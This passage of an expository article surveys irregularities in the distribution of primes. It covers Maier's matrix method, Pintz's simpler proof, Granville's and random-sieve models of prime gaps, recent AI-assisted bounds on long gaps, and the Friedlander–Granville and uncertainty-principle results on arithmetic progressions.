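We can now write the numbers from 210r + 1 to 210r + 10 as a row for each r. The ten rows form a matrix in which each column is an arithmetic progression with difference 210. Nine of the columns contain no primes, because every number in them is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. All the primes are therefore in the first column, which begins 211, 421, 631. Counting the primes in that column gives the total for the matrix, and dividing by the number of rows gives the average for an interval.

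These numbers are too small for Buchstab's formula to be accurate, and the deviations are far larger than those in the theorem. The proof needs a matrix whose intervals have length (log x)^λ.

### The full matrix

Andrew Granville's *Sums of Multiplicative Functions* outlines the argument using a matrix of integers. P is the product of the primes up to a bound z, and y = z^u. For each r with R ≤ r < 2R, the matrix has a row containing the integers from rP + 1 to rP + y. All the entries are then within about a factor of 2 of x = RP.

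If a column's starting number j shares a factor with P, the column contains no primes (except possibly j-th entries equal to a small prime, which cannot occur here since every entry exceeds P). If not, we expect the column to contain its fair share of the primes between x and 2x. There are about x/log x of these primes, and they are divided among φ(P) progressions, where φ(P) is the number of integers up to P that are coprime to P. The number of coprime columns is the number of quasi-primes up to y, about ω(u)·y/log z. Multiplying the two and dividing by R rows, the average number of primes in a row is about

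ω(u)·(y/log z)·(P/φ(P))·(1/log x).

By Mertens' theorem, P/φ(P) is about e^γ·log z. The two factors of log z cancel, leaving

e^γ·ω(u)·y/log x.

The expected number of primes in an interval of length y is y/log x, so the average row has e^γ·ω(u) times as many primes as expected. Some row has at least the average number of primes, and some row has at most the average. Some row therefore has more primes than expected if we choose u so that e^γ·ω(u) is above 1, and some row has fewer if we choose u so that it is below 1.

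We need z large enough that the interval is short compared with P. But P is roughly e^z and must be much smaller than x, so z can be at most a small multiple of log x. With z near this limit, an interval of length (log x)^λ has length z^u with u slightly above λ. Setting z = (log x)^(λ/u) gives larger values of u and uses fewer primes. By de Bruijn's result, some values of u above λ give an excess and others a deficit.

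The columns can begin at points other than zero. In *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences*, Granville and Soundararajan choose starting points that give too many or too few coprime columns, as in the block from 11 to 20 in the toy matrix.

### Counting the primes in the columns

The argument so far assumes that every coprime column contains its expected share of primes. For a fixed difference P, this follows from the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions. But here P grows almost as fast as a power of x, and the standard Siegel–Walfisz theorem covers only differences up to a power of log x.

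The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to the functions used to study primes in progressions, would give a good enough estimate of the number of primes in each column. Granville notes that one could then take R = P². Maier instead used Gallagher's 1970 theorem, which applies when x is at least a certain fixed power of P. If x = P^D, the relative error in the number of primes in a column is at most about a constant times e^(−D/κ), for some constant κ. This bound doesn't tend to zero for fixed D, but Maier only had to choose D large enough to make the error smaller than the difference between e^γ·ω(u) and 1.

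Gallagher's theorem fails if one of the functions attached to P has an exceptional zero, also called a Siegel zero, which is a real zero extremely close to 1. Almost all the primes could then fall in half of the coprime columns. Nobody has found such a zero or proved that none exists. But Edmund Landau and later Arnold Page proved that exceptional zeros are very rare, so there are infinitely many values of z for which P has none, and Maier used only those values.

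Soundararajan describes the proof as counting the same primes twice, once by rows and once by columns. If every interval of length (log x)^λ had the expected number of primes, the row total would differ from the column total by the factor e^γ·ω(u). The column total is proved, so the assumption about the rows must be wrong.

### Pintz's simpler proof

Gallagher's theorem is the hardest part of the proof, and Pintz found a way to avoid it. He makes x much larger relative to P by fixing N > 2 and setting z = (log x)^(1/N). Then P is about exp((log x)^(1/N)), which is smaller than any fixed positive power of x.

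For differences this small, a classical formula available by 1918 is enough. Apart from the effect of a possible exceptional zero, it gives the number of primes in a column with an error of at most about x·exp(−c√(log x)), for some constant c > 0. With each prime weighted by log p, the column's share is about x/φ(P), and φ(P) is at most about e^z. The error is therefore negligible if z is smaller than c√(log x), which is true for large x because N exceeds 2.

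The simpler proof gives a smaller deviation. The interval length (log x)^λ now equals z^(λN), so u = λN is more than 2λ. For λ = 3, u has to exceed 6, where e^γ·ω(u) differs from 1 by well under 0.01%. Maier's proof gives an excess of 0.5% for the same λ. But the theorem requires only some fixed deviation for each λ, and the simpler proof still gives one in each direction because ω never stops oscillating.

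Pintz also found a better way to handle exceptional zeros. If P has one, it comes from a particular divisor of P, and Pintz removes that divisor's largest prime factor from P. An exceptional zero for the new product would have to be a second one, which the theorem of Landau and Page rules out. Removing one prime hardly changes the number of quasi-primes unless that prime is very small, and a 1935 theorem of Carl Ludwig Siegel excludes that case.

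This makes every large z usable and shows that the irregular intervals are less isolated than they appear from Maier's proof. Pintz finds them between N and 3N for every sufficiently large N (this N is not the exponent above), whereas Maier's original argument would give only the range from N to e^(c√N).

Soundararajan avoids both difficulties in a similar way. He takes P to be a product of about half the primes between each power of 2 and the next. There are many such products, so he can choose one that isn't a multiple of the one difference for which Page's theorem might fail.

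### The size of the deviations

Vaughan states Maier's theorem with explicit constants. The upper limit of the ratio is at least the largest value of e^γ·ω(u) for u above λ, and the lower limit is at most its smallest value on the same range.

| λ | Upper limit is at least | Lower limit is at most | Limit in Cramér's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.0101 | 0.9290 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.0101 | 0.9989 | 1 |
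| 3 | 1.0052 | 0.9989 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.0001 | 0.9989 | 1 |

For λ above 2, the largest deviation the method guarantees is a deficit that approaches 10.9% as λ approaches 2. By λ = 3.5, the guaranteed excess is only about 0.01%. The true limits could be further from 1. For large u, the oscillations of quasi-prime counts shrink roughly like u^(−u), faster than any exponential.

Some shorter intervals are much more extreme. Erik Westzynthius proved in 1931 that some intervals contain no primes even though they are longer than log x by a factor that grows without limit. In *On intervals with few prime numbers* (2007), Maier and Stewart proved that some long intervals contain fewer primes than the average for their length.

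### Why tables of primes could not show the effect

The deviations are too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in any interval anyone could examine. At x = 10^18 and λ = 3, an interval is about 71,000 numbers long and should contain about 1,718 primes. An excess of 0.5% is 9 primes, while the standard deviation in Cramér's model is about 41. Somewhere below 10^18, the random set would even have intervals with excesses of nearly 20%, so finding an interval with 9 extra primes would be no evidence against the model.

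The excess becomes incompatible with the model only when its chance in a single interval falls below about 1/x. For a small proportion δ and an expected count μ, that chance is roughly exp(−δ²μ/2). With λ = 3, μ is (log x)², so the condition is

δ²·(log x)²/2 > log x, or log x > 2/δ².

For δ = 0.0052, the threshold is log x ≈ 74,000, so x would have about 32,000 digits. The interval would be about 4 × 10^14 numbers long and contain roughly 5.5 billion primes, about 28 million more than expected. Nobody could test so many numbers of that size for primality.

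Other values of λ don't make the effect practical to observe. For λ = 3.47, where the deficit is about 0.11%, the same calculation gives a threshold of log x ≈ 16,000. Then x has only about 7,000 digits, but the interval is about 4 × 10^14 numbers long. For λ just above 2, the deviation is larger, but the intervals contain so few primes that the threshold is far higher, at log x ≈ 10^26 for λ = 2.1.

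Averages over many carefully chosen intervals are much easier to test, and the toy matrix shows a large discrepancy with only ten rows. But one has to know to look just after multiples of a product of small primes, and a discrepancy among tiny blocks would have looked like another of the well-known local failures. Maier's theorem is surprising because the effect persists in intervals of length (log x)^λ for every λ, which no table of primes could have shown.

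### Rare exceptions to Selberg's result

Maier's theorem doesn't contradict Selberg's result about almost all intervals, because Maier's exceptions make up a vanishing proportion of the starting points.

The rows of the matrix begin at multiples of P, which make up only 1/P of the integers. Granville shows that for each λ there is a constant c such that more than x/exp((log x)^c) starting points up to x have an excess of the kind in Maier's theorem, and the same is true for deficits. This bound grows without limit, but as a proportion of all starting points it shrinks faster than any negative power of log x.

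For λ = 3, Selberg's bound on the variance allows the proportion of exceptions to be as large as a constant times 1/(δ²·log x). If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the true proportion lies between this upper bound and the lower bound from Maier's proof. Even with Pintz's improvements, the intervals that the proof finds are what he calls "a very thin subset" of all intervals of their length.

Unlike Selberg's result, Cramér's model allows no exceptions beyond some point, because a sum of independent random choices is extremely unlikely to deviate far from its mean, wherever the interval begins. But some integers are divisible by every small prime, and just after any such integer, the multiples of those primes always fall in the same places. Granville's later model preserves this pattern by choosing only among quasi-primes, the integers with no small prime factors, and it has the same irregularities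 as the primes.

### Longer intervals

Maier's theorem covers lengths that are a fixed power of log x. For longer intervals the ratio may well tend to 1, but Cramér's model also predicts that the error in an interval of length h is at most about √h, and this still fails. Adolf Hildebrand and Maier proved, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the error sometimes exceeds this bound for lengths up to exp((log x)^(1/2−ε)). Granville and Soundararajan later removed the assumption.

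A rough calculation explains the exponent 1/2. Suppose the interval has length h = exp((log x)^a), with a between 0 and 1. If z is close to log x, then h = z^u with u about (log x)^a/log log x. The relative deviation is roughly u^(−u), or exp(−u·log u). Since log u is about a·log log x, this is close to exp(−a·(log x)^a), which equals h^(−a). Random fluctuations in Cramér's model have relative size about h^(−1/2). If a is below 1/2, the deviation caused by small primes is larger, and the model's bound fails.

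Granville considers it plausible that the ratio tends to 1 for every interval whose length grows faster than any fixed power of log x, and that the square-root bound holds for lengths above exp((log x)^(1/2+ε)). He claims only that nobody can yet disprove these statements. He calls a much weaker conjecture presumably safe, namely that both hold for lengths above x^ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

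## The largest gaps between primes and the repaired random models

Cramér's model predicts that the largest gap between primes up to x is about (log x)². The calculation assumes that a long gap is equally likely to begin anywhere, but Maier's argument shows that some starting points are more likely than others. An interval of length about (log x)² that begins just after a multiple of all the small primes contains up to 10.9% fewer quasi-primes than average, so it is more likely to contain no primes. In 1995 Andrew Granville built this effect into a random model, which predicts a largest gap of at least 2e^(−γ)·(log x)², or about 1.1229(log x)².

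### Granville's model

Granville kept Cramér's random choices but applied them only to numbers without small prime factors. For the integers between x and 2x, he took a bound A that grows slightly more slowly than log x and discarded every multiple of a prime up to A. He then chose each remaining number n independently with probability (Q/φ(Q))/log n, where Q is the product of the primes up to A. The remaining numbers make up a proportion φ(Q)/Q of all integers, so this probability keeps the overall density at 1/log n.

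Near 10^18, for example, discarding the multiples of the primes up to 13 leaves 19.2% of the integers. The probability of choosing each remaining integer rises from 2.4% to 12.6%.

To find the long gaps, consider an interval of length y = c(log x)² that begins at a multiple of Q. Since A is close to log x, the length y is close to A². The Buchstab function equals 1/2 at 2, so the interval contains about y/(2·log A) numbers with no prime factor up to A. By Mertens' theorem, Q/φ(Q) is about e^γ·log A. The expected number of "primes" in the interval is therefore about

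(y/(2·log A))·(e^γ·log A/log x) = (e^γ/2)·y/log x ≈ 0.8905·c·log x.

The chance that the interval is empty is about x^(−0.8905c), compared with x^(−c) in Cramér's model.

This advantage outweighs the rarity of multiples of Q. Q is about e^A, which is smaller than any fixed positive power of x, so there are more than x^(1−ε) multiples of Q up to x for every ε > 0. About x^(1−0.8905c) of them should begin an empty interval, and this number grows with x if c is below 1/0.8905, or about 1.1229. The intervals don't overlap, so the choices in them are independent, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the random set almost surely has gaps this long at arbitrarily large x.

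The choice of A matters. If A were a fixed multiple of log x, Q would be a power of x and there would be far fewer starting points. If A were only √(log x), the interval would have length about A⁴, and the number of quasi-primes in it would be almost exactly average.

The argument gives only a lower bound because it uses intervals that start at multiples of Q, where the multiples of all the small primes coincide. Some other alignment might leave fewer quasi-primes, and then the random set would have even longer gaps.

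### The random sieve model

Granville's model uses only the primes up to A. Banks and colleagues built a model that uses every relevant prime. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds the primes near n by removing the multiples of each prime up to √n. In their random sieve model, one instead picks a random remainder for each prime p and removes every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. A number n belongs to the random set if no prime up to about n^0.56 removes it.

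The exponent is e^(−γ), about 0.5615, instead of 1/2 because stopping the sieve at √n would leave a density 12% too high. This discrepancy troubled Hardy and Littlewood.

This construction gives the right frequency for every prime pattern. The random removal for p leaves the whole pattern intact with probability 1 − ν(p)/p, which is the numerator of the factor for p in the singular series. Banks and colleagues proved that for patterns of up to √(log x) shifts, within a suitable range of distances, the counts almost surely differ from the Hardy–Littlewood prediction by little more than √x. In Granville's model, the error for a pattern of k shifts is at least about x/(log x)^(k+1), because the singular series also depends on the primes above A.

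The random sieve model is harder to analyse than the other two because the same random remainders determine whether each number belongs to the set. Whether n belongs is therefore no longer independent of whether n + 2 does.

### The interval sieve problem

The largest gap in the random sieve model depends on a problem that involves no probability. Take an interval of length y and, for each prime p up to √(y/log y), remove one residue class, the set of numbers with a given remainder on division by p. Let W(y) be the fewest numbers that can remain, over all choices of residue classes.

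Removing the multiples of each prime leaves about y/log y numbers, nearly all of them primes. A folklore conjecture holds that no other choice leaves substantially fewer. The best proven lower bound, which follows from Iwaniec's work on sieves, is only about 4y·log log y/(log y)², smaller than y/log y by a factor that grows without limit. Banks and colleagues list as an open problem either improving these bounds or finding a heuristic reason to believe the conjecture.

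A short calculation connects W(y) with gaps. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every arrangement of the residue classes modulo the small primes occurs equally often as the interval moves along the integers. There are about e^√(y/log y) arrangements. If y is of order (log x)², this number is smaller than any fixed positive power of x, so the best arrangement occurs often enough below x.

The larger primes must then remove the W(y) numbers that remain. Each of these numbers escapes all the larger primes with probability about log y/(1.1229·log x). If the escapes were independent, the chance that none occurs would be about exp(−W(y)·log y/(1.1229·log x)). An empty interval should appear below x when this chance is at least 1/x, which means

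W(y)·log y ≤ 1.1229·(log x)².

The predicted largest gap is the largest y that satisfies this inequality. If W(y) is about y/log y, as the folklore conjecture implies, the left side is y and the prediction is 1.1229(log x)². If a better arrangement exists, the predicted gap is longer. Banks and colleagues proved that this description is correct for their random set with probability 1, and gave the same formula for Granville's model.

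The proven bounds on W(y) allow the largest gap in the model to exceed 1.1229(log x)² by a factor of up to about log log x/(2·log log log x). That factor is still below 3 when x has a million digits, but it tends to infinity.

| Set | How its members arise | Hardy–Littlewood conjecture | Largest gap up to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's model | Independent choices among all integers | False, because the singular series is missing | (log x)² |
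| Granville's model | Independent choices among numbers without small prime factors | True, with a large error term | At least 1.1229(log x)²; exact size depends on W(y) |
| Random sieve model | Removal of one random residue class for each prime | True, with an error of about √x for small patterns | At least 1.1229(log x)²; exact size depends on W(y) |
| Primes | Removal of the multiples of each prime | Unproved | Unproved; 1.1229(log x)² if the random sieve model and the folklore conjecture are right |

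### What Siegel zeros would do

The folklore conjecture would be false if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, the exceptional zeros that also complicate Maier's proof. Granville proved that in this case, for infinitely many sieving bounds, the smallest possible number of survivors drops to the minimum that the linear sieve allows. When the sieving primes go up to the square root of the interval's length, that minimum is zero as a proportion of the average. *The Poisson tail conjecture for primes in short intervals* (Jha, 2026) concludes that the predicted ratio of the largest gap to (log x)² would then be unbounded.

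A rough argument shows how this could happen. Suppose a Siegel zero belongs to the difference q, so that over a long range almost all primes fall in half of the possible progressions with difference q. Choose a remainder r from the other half and consider the numbers qn + r below z². Any of them with no prime factor up to z is 1 or a prime, and this progression contains hardly any primes. Each prime p up to z that doesn't divide q divides qn + r exactly when n lies in a certain residue class modulo p. Removing these classes therefore leaves almost no values of n.

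A proof announced in November 2026 would exclude this possibility. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude and wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that both the statement and the proof are correct. The checked theorems also include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which a Siegel zero would contradict because it would be a zero of one of these functions close to 1.

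The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and that mathematicians have yet to work out what new ideas it contains. Several independent checkers accepted the code, so an error seems unlikely. But the absence of Siegel zeros would rule out only one way for the folklore conjecture to fail, and would not prove that removing multiples is the best choice.

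### What the record gaps can decide

The gap of 1,132 after a prime p near 1.7 × 10^15 is the most extreme known, with a ratio to (log p)² of 0.92. Here (log p)² is about 1,230, and multiplying it by Granville's constant gives 1,381. Longer gaps are known further out, but they are less extreme. *Frangible prime gaps* (2026) includes a gap of 1,220 after 80,873,624,627,234,849, with a ratio of 0.80.

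A ratio below 1 might seem to favour Cramér's constant over Granville's. However, Cramér's model also predicts ratios below 1 for numbers of this size. It gives roughly (x/log x)·e^(−g/log x) gaps of length at least g up to x. Setting this equal to 1 gives

g = log x·(log x − log log x).

Cadwell proposed this formula for the primes, and Banks and colleagues report that numerical calculations strongly support it. At x = 10^18, its value is 9% below (log x)². For the record prime it gives about 1,105, 27 less than the actual gap. Random fluctuations in the model are of order log p, about 35 here, so a difference of 27 is unremarkable.

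The tables don't test Granville's correction either, because they end before his effect begins. At 10^18, log x is about 41. Of the 1,681 numbers from 1 to 41², 251 have no prime factor up to 41, while an average interval of the same length contains 244 such numbers. So the intervals that should contain 11% fewer quasi-primes than average in the limit contain 3% more at this size. The two counts are roughly equal when the primes go up to 100, which corresponds to x near 10^43. Exhaustive searches for prime gaps have passed 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19, but remain far below 10^43.

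In *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, Freiberg (2026) also concludes that finite data cannot show which constant is correct. The case for 1.1229 is therefore purely theoretical. Granville's model and the random sieve model reproduce the pattern counts that Cramér's model gets wrong, and both put the constant at 1.1229 or higher.

### Where the Poisson law breaks down

Long prime gaps begin to deviate from Cramér's model well before reaching length (log x)². If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds, Gallagher's Poisson law implies that for fixed λ, a proportion e^(−λ) of gaps are longer than λ times the average. In Cramér's model, this proportion remains accurate when λ grows with x, as long as λ/log x tends to 0. Under the Poisson tail conjecture, e^(−λ) also gives the right order of magnitude for the primes, for every λ up to (log x)^(1−ε).

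Jha proved that a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture contradicts this. The strong form requires the conjecture to hold uniformly for patterns whose size grows with x, with an explicit bound on the error. If it holds, there are too many long gaps because of Maier's special starting points.

Let P be the product of the primes up to z. Suppose the intervals just after multiples of P contain (1 − δ)λ primes on average instead of λ. If the Poisson law applies within this group, each interval is empty with probability e^(−(1−δ)λ). The group makes up about e^(−z) of all intervals, so the contribution of its empty members to the overall proportion is

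e^(−z)·e^(−(1−δ)λ) = e^(−λ)·e^(δλ−z).

Once δλ exceeds z, this small group alone contributes more empty intervals than the Poisson law predicts for all intervals together.

The remaining question is how small λ can be. If the interval has length z^u, then δ is roughly u^(−u). A larger u allows a smaller z, which makes the special starting points more common, but it also makes the deficit δ smaller. The best compromise is a u of about √(2·log log x/log log log x), and then δλ overtakes z when λ reaches about

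exp(√(2·log log x·log log log x)).

Jha proved that the Poisson law fails from this scale onward. The scale grows faster than any fixed power of log log x but more slowly than any fixed positive power of log x. So the law fails for intervals that are, on a logarithmic scale, only slightly longer than the average gap.

The law does hold up to a smaller multiple of log x, with 1/7 in place of the factor 2 under the square root. Up to that point, the relative error in the number of long gaps is at most a constant times (log log x)^(−10). The larger scale is roughly the smaller one raised to the power 3.74, and the theorems don't determine whether the law holds between them.

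If the strong Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true, these results contradict part of a recent conjecture by Vivian Kuperberg. She proposed that the Poisson formula is asymptotically correct for intervals containing up to about (log log x)² primes, whenever λ grows more slowly than every fixed power of log x. Jha's scale of failure lies inside this range of λ, and the formula already fails there for intervals with no primes. Below the smaller scale, however, Jha's theorem supports Kuperberg's formula and extends it to intervals with many more primes.

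As with Maier's theorem, nobody could observe the effect directly. With λ = √(log x) and the 0.11% deficit at u = 3.47, δλ exceeds z only when x has about 10^43 digits.

### How long a gap mathematicians can prove

Proofs of long gaps start from a covering problem similar to the interval sieve. For each prime up to some bound w, one chooses a residue class so that the classes cover every number from 1 to y. For example, the odd numbers cover 1, 3 and 5, the numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 cover 2, and those that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5 cover 4. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a number N such that each of N + 1 to N + 5 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One such N is 31, which gives the composite numbers 32 to 36.

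In general, N can be as small as the product of the primes up to w, which is about e^w. Primes of this size are about w apart on average, so the covered interval has to be much longer than w to produce an unusually large gap. Paul Erdős and Robert Rankin first used most of the primes up to w to cover nearly all of the interval, then used each remaining prime to cover one leftover number. This limits the number of leftovers to about w/log w.

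For more than seventy years after Rankin's 1938 work, mathematicians improved only the constant in his bound. In 2014 James Maynard and, independently, Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao showed how to cover many leftover numbers with one reserve prime. The five then combined their methods to prove a stronger bound.

Two AI systems produced the latest improvements, in 2026. An argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changes the first stage of the construction by choosing residue classes at random with a bias towards zero, which makes it easy to calculate the chance that several composite numbers survive together. The reserve primes can then cover these survivors in groups. Freiberg worked out a simpler version with help from GPT-6 Astra. This version uses only elementary probability and standard facts about primes, and it already improves on Rankin's bound by a factor that grows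 without limit.

The stronger result is in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, a September 2026 manuscript that credits the proof to GPT-6 Astra. It keeps the older first stage and replaces the last one. Let Q now be the product of the primes up to w. Adding a multiple of Q to N preserves all the existing divisibility conditions, so the interval has many possible positions. The proof examines about e^w of them and uses primes much larger than w to make all the leftover numbers composite at once. It assigns a nonnegative weight to each position and shows that the weighted average number of leftovers without a suitable prime factor is less than 1, so at least one position has none.

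This method can deal with δw leftover numbers, for some small constant δ > 0, instead of w/log w. The extra factor of log w, which is about log log X for primes of size X, is exactly the improvement over Rankin's bound. Moving the interval increases N from about e^w to at most about e^(2w), which reduces the gap length for primes of a given size by only a constant factor.

The next table compares the bounds, without their constant factors, for an X with 10^100 digits. In it, log₂ means log log, log₃ means log log log, and so on.

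| Proof | Largest gap up to X, divided by log X | Value when X has 10^100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1935 | log₂X/(log₃X)² | 8 |
| Rankin, 1938 | log₂X·log₄X/(log₃X)² | 13 |
| Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao, 2014 | log₂X·log₄X/log₃X | 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | log₂X/log₄X | 136 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | (log₂X)²·log₄X/(log₃X)² | 3,050 |

For the same X, a largest gap of (log X)² would be about 2.3 × 10^100 times the average. The new bound is a large improvement on what had been proved, but is still far from the prediction of any of the random models.

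A heuristic calculation indicates that the proof loses so much because it can handle only δw leftover numbers. A leftover number near e^(2w) has no prime factor up to w, so it is prime with probability about 0.89·log w/w. If the leftovers were prime independently of one another, one of the e^w positions should make them all composite even when there are about w²/log w of them.

OpenAI published a complete Lean proof of its theorem with the manuscript. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (Freiberg, 2026) still listed both new bounds as unrefereed claims on 24 September, although a Lean version of each theorem is available and mathematicians have discussed the arguments on the Erdős Problems forum. Freiberg supports part of the Sol argument in his own exposition but does not check the Astra bound.

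A Lean proof is strong evidence for the theorem it states, but the written argument needs a separate check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thought the Lean code contained a valid solution. The formal statement of the prime gap theorem is short enough for readers to compare with the claim fairly easily.

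Upper bounds are even further from the predictions. Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz proved that gaps are at most of order x^0.525. Cramér's bound of order √x·log x depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof would make it unconditional. The proof would also settle that the count of primes up to x typically deviates from li(x) by less than Cramér's model predicts.

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture could bring the lower bound on the largest gap much closer to Cramér's prediction of (log x)². Banks and colleagues proved that if a suitable average form of the conjecture holds with an error of at most about x^(1−c), then the largest gap is at least about 1.1229·c·(log x)². An error near √x gives c = 1/2 and a bound of 0.56(log x)², which would match the order of magnitude of Cramér's prediction but would not show that his constant is wrong. The bound would exceed (log x)² only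 if the error were below about x^0.11, but even the count of single primes deviates from its expected value by nearly √x infinitely often.

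## The same irregularity in arithmetic progressions and other sequences

Maier's method works for arithmetic progressions as well as for intervals. Every prime that does not divide q leaves a remainder coprime to q when divided by q, and there are φ(q) such remainders. For each such remainder a, let π(x; q, a) be the number of primes up to x that leave remainder a. The primes are evenly spread modulo q if each of these counts is close to π(x)/φ(q). For a fixed q, the ratio of each count to π(x)/φ(q) tends to 1 as x grows. It is harder to determine how large q can be, relative to x, for the primes to remain evenly spread.

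If its choices are restricted to numbers coprime to q, Cramér's model predicts, as Pintz notes, that primes are spread evenly among the progressions with difference q = x/(log x)^B for every B above 2. Each progression contains about (log x)^B numbers up to x, as many as one of Maier's intervals. There are fewer than x² progressions to check, so the Chernoff bound rules out exceptions once the expected number of primes in each grows faster than log x, as it does when B is above 2.

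The next table compares this prediction with the ranges that Granville lists.

| Size of q | Progressions with about the expected number of primes | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to any fixed power of log x | All | Proved (Siegel–Walfisz) |
| Up to about √x | All | Conditional on the generalized Riemann hypothesis |
| Up to about √x | All remainders, for almost all q | Proved (Bombieri–Vinogradov) |
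| Up to x^(1−ε) | All | Open, but Granville believes it |
| Up to x/(log x)^(2+ε) | Almost all remainders, for almost all q | Proved (Barban–Davenport–Halberstam) |
| Up to x/(log x)^B, with B above 2 | All | Predicted by Cramér's model, but false |

Alpöge's Lean proof would make the second row unconditional.

### The Friedlander–Granville theorem

In 1989 John Friedlander and Andrew Granville proved that the last row of the table is false. For every B they found a constant δ > 0 with the following property. If q is large and doesn't have too many small prime factors, then for some x between φ(q)(log q)^B and twice that number, some remainder mod q has at least 1 + δ times the expected number of primes up to x. For another x in the same range, some remainder has at most 1 − δ times the expected number.

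A small example, with the prime q = 2111 and the remainder 210, shows the cause. For j from 1 to 10, the number 210 + 2111j shares a factor with 210 whenever j does, which is for every j except 1. So at most one of these numbers, 2321, can be prime. The remainders 420, 630 and so on up to 2100 also give at most one prime each in this range of j. Below 23,221 these ten remainders have only 6 primes between them, whereas an even spread would give them about 12.

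The proof uses a matrix with entries rP + jq, where P is again a product of small primes, q is coprime to P and rP is less than q. Each row is the whole progression with remainder rP modulo q, up to about x = yq. As in Maier's matrix, each column is a progression with difference P, and the number of columns that can contain primes is the number of quasi-primes up to y. Rows in which r shares a factor with q contain no primes. The other rows contain on average e^γ·ω(u) times the expected number of primes, the same factor as for intervals.

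If many small primes divide q, they cannot also divide P, and φ(q) already accounts for their effect. This is why the theorem restricts the small prime factors of q.

The remainders rP grow with x, but Friedlander and Granville used a different matrix to prove that the expected count also fails for fixed remainders such as 1. For every fixed nonzero a, it fails for some q between x/(log x)^B and twice that size. Such failures are rare. By the Barban–Davenport–Halberstam theorem, they affect at most a proportion of order 1/(log x)^B of the progressions with q up to x/(log x)^B.

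Cramér's model also predicts an error of at most about √(x/q) for each progression modulo q, up to a factor of log x. Granville and Soundararajan proved that this prediction fails for every q above x/exp((log x)^(1/2−ε)). Friedlander, Granville, Hildebrand and Maier had proved failure in comparable ranges in *Oscillation theorems for primes in arithmetic progressions and for sifting functions* (1991), but only assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

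### The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture

Many proofs need the primes to be evenly spread only on average over q. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 bounds the sum, over all q up to some limit Q, of the largest error for any remainder and any endpoint up to x. For every A, this sum is at most a constant times x/(log x)^A when Q = √x/(log x)^B, for some B that depends on A.

In 1968 Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam conjectured that Q can be much larger. The strong form of their conjecture allows Q = x/(log x)^B, again with B depending on A. The weaker form allows only Q = x^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0.

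Friedlander and Granville refuted the strong form. The same P and the same rows work for many values of q at once, so the errors for a single remainder a can accumulate instead of cancelling. For Q = x/(log x)^B, with any fixed B, there are arbitrarily large a and x for which the errors between Q and 2Q add up to at least a constant times x/log x. The strong form would require them to be smaller than this by any chosen power of log x. Friedlander and Granville later showed that the bound for a given A also fails at

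Q = x/exp((A − ε)·(log log x)²/log log log x),

which is eventually smaller than x/(log x)^B for every fixed B.

The weaker form remains open. *Levels of Distribution and the Affine Sieve* (2014) notes that nobody had proved a bound of this kind for any power of x above √x. According to *Primes in intervals of bounded length* (2014), a generalized version of the weaker form would imply that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 6 apart, because at least two of n, n + 2 and n + 6 would be prime for infinitely many n.

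Whether the errors accumulate depends on the prime factors of the remainder a. If a has at most a constant times log log x distinct prime factors, as almost all integers do, the positive and negative errors nearly cancel for all Q up to x/(log x)^B, for a suitable B. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, this cancellation fails for some a with slightly more prime factors, but still fewer than (log log x)^(1+ε).

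### The uncertainty principle

Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley proved in 2000 that sums of two squares have irregularities like those in Maier's theorem. This suggested that the cause was not specific to primes. In *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences*, Granville and Soundararajan proved a general theorem that covers both cases.

For a given sequence, let h(p)/p be the proportion of its members that are divisible by the prime p. For the sequence of all integers, h(p) = 1. For the primes, h(p) = 0, since p divides only one of them. The natural prediction for progressions treats divisibility by different primes as independent and assumes that the number of members with remainder a modulo q depends only on the common factors of a and q. The theorem shows that this prediction must fail somewhere if h never exceeds 1 and

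∑ (1 − h(p))·(log p)/p ≥ α·log log x,

where the sum runs over the primes below log x and α is a positive constant. Since the sum of (log p)/p alone is about log log x, α measures how strongly the sequence avoids multiples of small primes. It can be close to 1 for the primes and close to 1/2 for sums of two squares. For the sequence of all integers the sum is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Sequences for which h(p) is well above 1 for many primes have large irregularities for simpler reasons.

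The theorem has two conclusions. First, for every u, the count in some progression with difference at most x/(log x)^u differs from the prediction by at least a fixed proportion of the average count per coprime remainder. Second, the sequence must be irregular either in some interval longer than (log x)^u or in some progression whose difference is smaller than any fixed power of x. The name "uncertainty principle" refers to the second conclusion, since a sequence cannot be regular in both these intervals and these progressions.

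The general theorem guarantees only tiny deviations. For the primes, the smallest u to which it applies directly is 50,000, where it guarantees a deviation on the order of e^(−158,000,000) times the expected number. Dividing longer intervals into pieces extends the result to shorter ones. Arguments designed for a particular sequence give far larger deviations.

### Why the irregularity is unavoidable

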